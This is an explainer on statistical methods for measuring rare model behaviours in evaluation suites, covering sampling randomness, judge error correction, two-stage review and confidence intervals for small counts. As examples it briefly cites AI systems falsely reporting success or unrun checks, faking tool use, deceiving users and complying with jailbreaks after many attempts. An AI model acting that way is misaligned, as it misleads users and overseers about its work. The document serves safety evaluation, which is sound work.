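# How evaluation suites should score rare or inconsistently shown model behaviours

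## What makes a model behaviour rare or inconsistent

A language model may give a different answer when it is sent the same question again. Usually only the wording changes, but sometimes the difference matters a good deal. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Behaviour can also vary with phrasing, as when a coding assistant that normally reports its failures falsely claims success under one phrasing of the task.

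Developers and outside testers look for such behaviours with evaluation suites, which are sets of prompts with a fixed procedure for running a model on them and scoring the results. Suites can easily score a behaviour that appears in half of all answers, but it is much harder to produce a number that people can compare and act on when the behaviour appears once in a thousand answers, only for some requests, or only in last month's version of the model.

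### How a suite runs and judges a model

The prompt is everything the model receives at the start, including the user's request, any standing instructions, and any scenario the testers have built. A run is one complete response to a prompt. If the model works as an agent, which means it can search, edit files or call other programs before it finishes, a run is one complete attempt at a task. A judge then decides whether the run shows the behaviour. The judge may be a person, a program that checks the result, or a second language model with written instructions.

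*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure at OpenAI. The team took past ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only that last reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. The rate for each category was the number of flagged replies divided by the total number of replies. The team froze the judge model's instructions beforehand so that it could repeat the same measurement on real traffic after the new model's release.

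### Why one prompt gives different answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and in ordinary use it then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the text and the cycle starts again. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how far the draw favours the top candidates. If token *i* has the score zᵢ, its probability is

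pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a worked example of an invented customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
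| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

In the toy example, the model denies the request in about 1 out of 1,000 runs at temperature 0.5, about 2 out of 100 at temperature 1 and 8 out of 100 at temperature 2, with the same model and prompt throughout. A published rate therefore means little without the sampling settings. Real models do not always follow this pattern, because a behaviour usually depends on many tokens in a row. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates for four models at several temperatures. The rates stayed broadly stable for three models and fell as the temperature rose for the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B.

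Runs of the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round numbers, and the rounded sum of a long list depends on the order of addition. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch affects that order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting differences in the last digit can swap the top two tokens when their scores are nearly equal. Thinking Machines Lab, in a paper that Willison (2025) quoted, traced most of the variation between runs to server load, which changes from moment to moment and changes the batch size with it.

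This numerical noise probably has little direct effect on rare behaviours. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured its effect on single tokens and found it significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 or 1. The noise should therefore hardly change how often a one-in-a-thousand token appears. But it can change a close choice between tokens early in a run, and so alter everything that follows.

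In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that a model's results can vary between identical runs. They ran three models on 500 programming tasks, ten times in each of twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical repeats, and temperature 0 did not remove the spread. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens matched exactly. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first looked inside a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

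An agent's behaviour can also vary because its environment changes between runs. A web page changes, a database gains a row, or a connection times out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that testers can often make the random draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, but fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page from changing. Recorded or simulated tool responses can remove this variation from a test, but they make the test somewhat less realistic.

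### Runs, prompts and model variants

Inconsistency between runs of one prompt is what all this randomness produces. The quantity that describes it is the elicitation probability, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define as the probability that an output sampled from a given prompt has the behaviour:

p(x) = P(a run on prompt x shows the behaviour)

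A single run shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. To estimate p(x), the probability that prompt x produces the behaviour, testers run the prompt many times and take the share of runs that show it. In a study of Anthropic models, Jones and colleagues found many prompts with probabilities above zero but below 0.01. The model refused some of these prompts nearly every time, but repeated sampling occasionally produced useful instructions.

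Elicitation probabilities also differ between prompts, often enormously. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* attributes much of the risk to the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Circumstances matter as much as wording. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models misuse dangerous tools, found misuse rates of 2.2% for OpenAI's o3 and 7.8% for o4-mini in its standard tests. Under pressure, models with such low scores reached rates of up to 59.3%.

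The behaviour rate averages over these differences. For N prompts of equal weight it is

R = [p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(x_N)] / N

R depends on both the model and the set of prompts. Adding ten prompts that apply pressure raises R, even though the model hasn't changed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises current tests of model tendencies because they often reduce behaviour to one summary figure that depends on the mix of situations.

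Behaviour can also vary between variants of a model, which may differ in the random seed of their training, checkpoint (a saved stage of training), fine-tuning, numerical precision or surrounding software. In the programming tests of Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks inside one piece of agent software and 34.9% inside another. A new version can also introduce a behaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to use the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if they had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. Users may not know that they have a new variant, since providers, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, may swap in new checkpoints or fine-tuned versions without changing the model name.

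It is useful to keep these sources of variation separate because more data on one does not make up for a lack of data on another. Running a single prompt four thousand times gives a precise estimate of its elicitation probability, but not of the probability for a different phrasing. Similarly, running thousands of prompts on one checkpoint leaves the next checkpoint untested.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

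Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) separates tests of whether a model "can" do something from tests of whether it "wants" to. These two properties are usually called capability and propensity, or tendency. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a model as having a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, and defines its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to instruct someone in building a bioweapon but decline to do so. Developers also make this distinction. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit while completing them.

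One occurrence in 100 runs matters differently in different kinds of test. If the task is to break into a practice server, one genuine success shows that the model is capable of the attack. The 99 failures do little to weaken that conclusion, because better instructions or more attempts might raise the success rate. The main worry is luck, since a correct answer to a multiple-choice question with four options could easily be a guess. If the test is for lying to users, one lie in 100 runs shows that the rate is above zero, but the 99 honest runs are also evidence. How much the lie matters depends on how often it recurs, in what circumstances, and with what consequences.

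Testers often use different methods to show that a behaviour exists and to measure how likely it is. Red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that bring out a behaviour, can show that the behaviour exists but not how likely it is in ordinary use. Apollo Research treats measuring that likelihood as the role of benchmarking, which runs a model over a fixed dataset. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teaming samples only a tiny, hand-picked region of possible situations, and that a benchmark average describes performance on only one collection of items. They propose instead that testers vary a suspected cause, such as the incentive to deceive, step by step and trace how the probability of the behaviour changes.

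That would explain more than an average does. But someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how many cases to expect. A behaviour rate over realistic prompts is the right quantity for this, even if it explains nothing. The criticism is a good reason to publish the prompt set along with the rate.

### Two models with the same average

Imagine a suite that tests whether a coding agent claims to have run checks it never ran. It has 20 prompts, and the testers run each one 20 times on two models.

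| | Prompt 1 | Each of prompts 2 to 20 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Model B | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 400 (5%) |

If the counts were the true elicitation probabilities, requests like prompt 1 would trigger the false claim from model A every time, even on a retry, and other requests never would. The developer could reproduce the fault at will, which would make it far easier to study and repair. Model B would have no such trigger. Any request could produce the false claim, a retry would usually avoid it, and a heavy user would eventually see it.

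A change in traffic also affects the two models differently. If requests like prompt 1 make up one in 10,000 of real users' requests, model A's rate in deployment drops from 5% to 0.01%. If they make up half, it rises to 50%. Model B's rate stays at 5% in both cases. A suite that ran each prompt only once could not have told the models apart with any confidence, because it would find exactly one case in model A and an average of one in model B, with none about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The mean doesn't show how the models differ, but other ways of combining the same 400 results give them very different scores.

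### Why small rates matter at scale

Deployment, the use of a model by real users, runs at far greater volume than any test. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of prompts, against billions processed daily in deployment. The basic arithmetic is a multiplication, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* gives as

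expected cases = number of runs × probability per run

At a million runs a day, a behaviour with a rate of one in a million produces about one case a day. At a billion runs it produces a thousand. Some days will pass without a case, since the chance of at least one case in n runs is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is the elicitation probability of the prompt in question. For a million runs at one in a million each, this comes to about 63%, and over a week it exceeds 99.9%. A suite of 400 runs, meanwhile, would catch the behaviour about once in 2,500 attempts.

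Williams and colleagues, for example, found calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations in production. At a million conversations a day, that would be about 350 cases daily, yet a test of 400 random conversations would have only about a 13% chance of containing at least one. Much larger samples can still miss rarer behaviours. The OpenAI team acknowledges that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance of catching it is about 10%.

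*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that current safety suites search for inputs that produce harmful outputs but neglect the randomness of the outputs themselves, so a model can pass as safe and still produce rare harmful outputs when deployed at scale. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's refusals, that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after perhaps a million real ones.

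The multiplication is accurate only if the test suite has the same mix of prompts as real traffic. If it does, models A and B would each make 50,000 false claims a day at a million runs a day, and all of model A's would come from one kind of request. The formula also leaves out severity, so it counts a rude reply, which is a nuisance, the same as working instructions for a nerve agent, which could be a disaster.

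### From a run to a published score

Evaluators must define the behaviour before counting it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* applies three nested definitions of failure: harmful outputs only, harmful outputs plus other non-refusals, and both of these plus gibberish. The same runs can therefore yield three different rates. Evaluators then choose a judge and work out what they can conclude from a small or zero count. They pick an aggregation rule, the formula that combines the results of a prompt's repeated runs into one score, and may report consistency separately. Next they decide how to weight the prompts and whether to combine results from several model variants into one number. If the behaviour is too rare to count, they need an indirect way to estimate its rate, and if the score will inform a release, they need a forecast for deployment.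 Finally, they choose how to report the tail, the small part of the results that holds the rarest or most severe outcomes, and which behaviours the suite should keep testing.

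## Judging single transcripts when the behaviour is rare

A judge works from the transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and did during a run. Sometimes a script is enough, such as one that searches the transcript for the tests a coding agent claims to have run. More commonly, evaluators send the transcript and a written definition of the behaviour to a second language model, which answers yes or no or gives a score, often from 0 to 100.

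Evaluators can read such a score in two ways. They can take the number the judge writes, or they can look up the probability q(k) that the judge gave to each possible score k and compute the average:

s = Σ k · q(k) / Σ q(k)

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use the judge's probability-weighted average score for EMERGE, their benchmark of emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow task starts to misbehave on unrelated ones. Using the average instead of the most likely score can change the verdict. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 25 and 40% to a score of 40, the most likely score is 25 but the average is 31. If scores below 30 count as misaligned, the run is misaligned by its most likely score but not by its average.

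A judge can miss a real case or flag a clean run, so two numbers are needed to describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of runs with the behaviour that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of runs without the behaviour that the judge does not flag, and 1 minus specificity is the false-positive rate. The base rate, here the behaviour rate R, is the true share of runs that show the behaviour.

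To measure sensitivity and specificity, evaluators need a sound test and runs with trustworthy labels, usually from people. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, audited DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive, whose creators had reported 97.1% agreement between judge and humans. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed, although the judge was given it. In one prompt, the model was told to present proof of a donation but not that the donation hadn't happened. A judge following its instructions would flag an innocent answer as deception.

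### Why most flags are false

Suppose a suite makes 100,000 runs and the behaviour appears in 0.1% of them. The judge has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the behaviour | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Runs without it | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only one run in 1,000 shows the behaviour, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the other 999. There are about ten false flags for at most one correct flag, so fewer than 9% of the flags are correct and the apparent rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

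The same kind of error hardly matters for a common behaviour. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-on skills for AI agents, using a classifier with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate only to 26.5%, because the misses and false flags nearly cancelled out. If the true rate had been 0.1%, the same classifier would have flagged about 5.9%.

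Specificity also depends on the material. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of deception, on harmless falsehoods such as sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor's rehearsed line. The probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of these replies. If only 1% of a suite's clean runs were of this kind, they would add about 0.9 percentage points to the false-positive rate, nine times the true rate in the example. Evaluators who measure specificity on ordinary conversations will miss these errors.

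A low flag rate limits how high a judge's false-positive rate can be. If a judge flags 35 runs in 100,000, at most 35 flags are false, so its false-positive rate on those runs is at most about 0.035%. But a low flag rate is little evidence of how often the judge misses the behaviour. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model judge for agents that handle customer transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. Where that judge reported no defects, the result put no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

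### Correcting the measured rate

If evaluators know the judge's errors, they can work backwards from the flags. Write F for the share of flagged runs, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Flags come from real cases and from clean runs, so

F = R · Se + (1 − R) · (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in R gives F = R · (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

R = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model judges. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), the corrected failure rate is the judge's failure rate minus the false-positive rate, all divided by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the example, this is (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.00094 / 0.94, or exactly 0.1%.

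This works because the example supplies the exact specificity. In practice evaluators have only an estimate, and a small error in it ruins the result:

| Specificity assumed (true value 99.0%) | Corrected rate (true value 0.10%) |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.006%, an impossible value |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.63% |

An error in sensitivity does far less harm. Assuming 85% instead of 95% gives 0.11%.

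Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate when people have labelled m₀ clean runs and m₁ runs with the behaviour, and the judge has scored n test runs:

Var(R) ≈ [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − R)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + R² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

In the example, with 1,000 labelled clean runs and 100 labelled positive ones, the specificity term makes up about 99% of the variance. The 95% margin is roughly ±0.66 percentage points around an estimate of 0.1%. People would have to label about 81,000 clean runs to reduce the margin to ±0.1 points, which is still as large as the rate. More labels could not reduce it below about ±0.07 points, because chance variation in the number of flags among 100,000 runs produces that much by itself.

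### How the correction has fared in tests

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on tests of 1,000 items, with 200 human labels to measure its errors. They were estimating accuracy, so the judge marked correct answers rather than a behaviour, but the algebra is the same. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where false positives and false negatives happened to cancel. Intervals corrected for the judge's errors contained it close to 95% of the time.

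They then used GPT-4.1-mini to predict votes on Chatbot Arena, where users choose which of two models gave the better reply. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models they studied, and its intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which may be adequate for a win rate near one half but is useless for a behaviour that appears in one run out of a thousand.

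The same work compares using a fixed number of human labels to measure the judge's errors with using them to label random runs and count how many show the behaviour. Correcting for the judge's errors gave the more precise estimate only if the judge was accurate enough for the rate being estimated. None of seven judges met that condition on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The condition is much stricter for rare behaviours. At a true rate of 0.1%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 99.9% on both.

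Comparing models is riskier still, because evaluators often save labels by measuring a judge's errors on one model and applying the correction to others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

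Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J, which is Se + Sp − 1, for each model, because errors from sharing a calibration across models grow in proportion to 1/J. This is sensible, but a high J doesn't prevent large relative errors when the behaviour is rare. The judge in the worked example has a J of 0.94. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 0.1%, and the judge's specificity is 99% on the first and 98.8% on the second, perhaps because the second writes in a more dramatic style. If the evaluators use 99% for both, the second model's corrected rate is 0.31%, about three times the first's.

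Fiedler found a different estimator, PPI++, more dependable. It starts from the share of positives among human-labelled runs of the model under test. It adds a weighted adjustment for the difference between the judge's positive rates on the full test and on the labelled runs. In the biology comparison it got the direction right, although it put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. When the judge is poor, the weight shrinks and the estimate relies more on the human labels. In the rare-behaviour example the weight would be only about 0.09, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on those labels, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled runs would contain one real case on average.

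### Cut-offs and panels of judges

With a graded score, the evaluators also have to choose where misbehaviour begins. Take two invented models, C and D, with 10,000 runs each and a scale on which 0 is worst:

| Cut-off | Model C, runs below it | Model D, runs below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 4 |
| 30 | 17 | 15 |
| 50 | 27 | 55 |

C looks three times as bad as D at the strictest cut-off but half as bad at the loosest. Neither ranking is wrong, because C produces more extreme cases and D produces more borderline ones.

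Measured rates also depend heavily on how replies are scored. Gupta and colleagues rescored fixed sets of replies from fine-tuned models using different judges and rules. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted as misaligned. A judge that favours round numbers may well give a score of 30 often, so "below 30" and "30 or below" can produce different rates. The rate also depends on which replies are included in the denominator. In one of their own experiments, 54 of 1,200 replies were misaligned, or 4.5%. They reported 5.88% because they followed the usual practice of counting only coherent replies, of which there were 918.

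Domingues and colleagues checked whether such choices change the order of models. By default, EMERGE counts a reply as misaligned if it scores below 30 for behaviour and above 50 for coherence. They tried 15 combinations of the two cut-offs, from 10 to 50 for behaviour and from 30 to 70 for coherence, on eight models with 13 fine-tuning datasets. The rank correlation with the default order never fell below 0.976, the value produced by swapping one pair of neighbouring models. All the swaps were among four closely spaced models in the middle. This is good evidence that the ranking is sound, but most of those models misbehaved often after fine-tuning. With a dozen cases per model, reclassifying a handful of runs could reorder the whole ranking.

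EMERGE also uses two judges from different companies, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini. They ranked the eight models in the same order, and their verdicts on single replies agreed with a Cohen's kappa (κ) of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. But two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, and agreement with human labels averaged only about 0.6 across the eight behaviours, and 0.30 for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These figures are rough, since one person did all the labelling and each behaviour had only about 22 labelled replies. The team had also picked a larger share of difficult replies than the full set contains, but reweighting the labels to correct for this lowered the agreement of every judge they tried.

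The team also tried several ways to combine the two scores into one verdict on a reply:

| Rule for calling a reply misaligned | κ with human labels | κ reweighted to the full set of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 0.740 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 0.624 | 0.525 |
| Average of the two scores below 30 | 0.729 | 0.582 |
| Both below 30 | 0.706 | 0.597 |
| Either below 30 | 0.660 | 0.547 |

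No combination rule clearly beats the better single judge, but the reweighted figures rest on only about 35 effective labels, too few to settle the question. For rare behaviours, however, it makes a large difference whether both judges must flag a transcript or either one is enough. If two judges like the one in the worked example made independent errors, requiring both to flag would leave about 90 real cases and 10 false ones, while accepting a flag from either would leave almost 100 real cases and about 1,990 false ones. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's false flags, requiring both would leave about 500 false cases, and only about 15% of the flagged cases would be real.

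### Reviewing in two stages

The more reliable approach is to use a cheap judge as a filter and then have a stronger judge, a person, or both in turn examine every flag closely. In the example, reviewers would examine 1,094 transcripts instead of 100,000 and, if they made no errors, confirm 95 cases. Since the second stage removes false flags, evaluators can let the filter flag more transcripts. A filter with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity would catch 99 of the 100 cases but require about 10,100 reviews.

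*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a two-stage design of this kind to count documented pregnancies and fetal harm in police crash reports, where the overall rate was near one in a thousand. According to the paper, the Rogan-Gladen correction is meaningless at that rate unless specificity is nearly perfect. But 78.2% of the reports that passed the first filter were true cases, so the correction worked well there. The worked example has a much weaker filter and still shows the gain. If a model judge does the second stage and its specificity is off by 0.6 points, the count changes by about 6 runs, compared with about 600 if the same judge had scored all 100,000. Evaluators have to measure that specificity on flagged runs, because a judge has already misclassified the negatives among them once.

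Reviewing flags can't reveal what the filter missed. For that, evaluators also review a random sample of the unflagged runs and scale up what they find:

estimated cases = confirmed flags + (unflagged runs / sampled runs) × cases found in the sample

The second part is very noisy. In the example, 5 cases remain among 98,906 unflagged runs, so a sample of 2,000 would probably contain none. If it contained one, the estimate would jump from 95 to about 144. Finding none would still be compatible with nearly 150 missed cases at the usual 95% level. The sample can therefore reveal a filter that misses most of the behaviour, but it can't confirm that a filter misses only a little.

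Evaluators can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the filter's cut-off, provided they record each run's chance of selection and weight the run by one divided by that chance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends that validation samples follow the same random design and weights as the main measurement. Otherwise the measured error rates describe a convenient set of examples rather than the population being measured. Evaluators still need to sample from every score range, because a filter can be wrong even when its score is far from the cut-off.

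### Why accuracy and area under the curve mislead

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The judge in the worked example scores 99.0%, while a judge that never flags anything scores 99.9%.

The area under the curve (AUC) has a subtler fault, which is that two judges can have the same AUC even if one makes reviewers check far more false flags. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with the behaviour gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean run, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off or on the base rate. Suppose one judge ranks 98% of the real cases above every clean run and scores the other 2% at random, while another ranks every real case above 99% of the clean runs but below the remaining 1%. Both have an AUC of 0.99. In the 100,000 runs, a reviewer who starts with the most suspicious scores would find 98 real cases before any false flag with the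 first judge, but would have to check 999 false flags before finding a real case with the second.

Developers of a judge should therefore report its sensitivity at fixed, low false-positive rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, choosing rates comparable to or below the base rate they expect. If they plot the full curve, a logarithmic axis for the false-positive rate keeps these low rates visible. A suite that uses the judge should publish the number of flags, the share that reviewers confirmed, and both the raw and the corrected rate. Sensitivity and specificity should be reported with the number of labels used to estimate them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, gives specificity as 91 correct out of 94 and carries the uncertainty into its final intervals by redrawing both error rates 10,000 times. Gupta and colleagues add to this list the judge's version,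 instructions and temperature, and the exact decision rule, including how it treats a score equal to the cut-off.

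## What a small count, or none, can show

Even if the judge never made a mistake, a small count would be consistent with a wide range of rates. The arithmetic is simplest if every run has the same probability p of showing the behaviour and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run does not change the probability for the next.

### When no run shows the behaviour

Since the probabilities of independent runs multiply, the chance of seeing nothing in n runs is

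P(none in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a suite of 500 runs has a 61% chance of missing the behaviour (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Kaur (2026) calculated this chance for suites of different sizes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from the security company APIsec's research group. In the table, 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest suite Kaur examined.

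| True rate | 250 runs | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A row of zeros at the rare end of a chart can therefore come entirely from having too few runs. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this the empty-tail artifact, with an example from its own data. The experiment made tools fail at random, at set rates, to study how models responded. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 test cells contained a failure, because there were too few trials for one to be likely. On a summary curve, this would have looked like the effect dying away. The paper recommends checking the number of events in each cell before drawing conclusions from the curve.

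The same formula shows which rates a clean result makes implausible. Set the chance of seeing nothing to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 runs without the behaviour, evaluators cannot rule out rates up to about 1% (0.99% by the exact formula). If the true rate were above that limit, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, evaluators need about 3/p runs, or about 3,000 for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

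The rule is best known from *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in a medical journal in 1983. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 in the medical literature but describes its origin as unknown. Doctors had the same problem as evaluators do now. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read reports of operations without complications.

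People can easily mistake the limit for an estimate. Drug companies apply the rule to side effects that trials never found but patients reported later, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some of them look more frequent than they are. A suite with 30 clean runs has a limit of about 10%, which is high only because there were so few runs.

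Limits also become too pessimistic when added together, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose evaluators check the same 300 runs for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and find none. The rule of three gives a limit of 1% for each kind, so adding the limits would allow for misbehaviour in as many as 20% of runs. But no run contained any of the 20 kinds, so the rule also applies to the whole group and gives a limit of 1%.

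The upper limit on the behaviour's rate is higher if the judge misses some real cases. If the judge catches a known share Se of real cases and flags none in n runs, the limit is 3/(n · Se). For a judge that catches a fifth of real cases and flags none in 300 runs, the limit is about 5%.

### Intervals for one or three occurrences

When the count is not zero, evaluators usually report an interval around the observed share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended the standard formula. For a share R̂ of n runs, the 95% interval is

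R̂ ± 1.96 · √[R̂(1 − R̂)/n]

This relies on the Central Limit Theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. It works well for the kind of score Miller had in mind, such as 65.5% on 5,000 maths questions. It fails near zero for two reasons. The formula calculates the spread from the observed share, so a share of zero gives a spread of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. Small counts also have a lopsided distribution, while the bell curve is symmetrical, so the lower end of the interval often falls below zero.

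Here are four 95% intervals for a suite of 300 runs:

| Method | 0 of 300 | 1 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.32% to 0.99% | −0.13% to 2.13% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.22% | 0.01% to 1.84% | 0.21% to 2.89% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.06% to 1.86% | 0.34% to 2.90% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.83% | 0.04% to 1.55% | 0.28% to 2.64% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count. Its upper end is the behaviour rate that would produce a count this low or lower 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate that would produce a count this high or higher 2.5% of the time. When the count is zero, the upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

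The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve, but it calculates the spread separately for each candidate rate, so it still has width when the count is zero. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. With k occurrences in n trials, the updated distribution is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and the interval covers its middle 95%. When k is zero, the convention is to set the lower end to zero.

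Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that how often the normal interval misses the true value varies erratically, and that common textbook rules for when to trust it are misleading. They recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, extended the criticism to language model evaluations. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true rates and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal interval meant to contain it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, came close to their targets. Bowyer and colleagues judged the Clopper-Pearson interval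 too wide.

The drop from 95% to 92.5% understates the problem for rare behaviours, because those simulations drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so few were near zero. With a true rate of 0.1% and 300 runs, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 26% of the time, mainly because 74% of such suites find nothing and report an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues warn in their title against using the formula below "a few hundred datapoints", although they deny that any fixed threshold exists. More runs do not solve the problem by themselves, because the expected number of occurrences matters more than the number of runs. Even a suite of 10,000 runs will often miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000.

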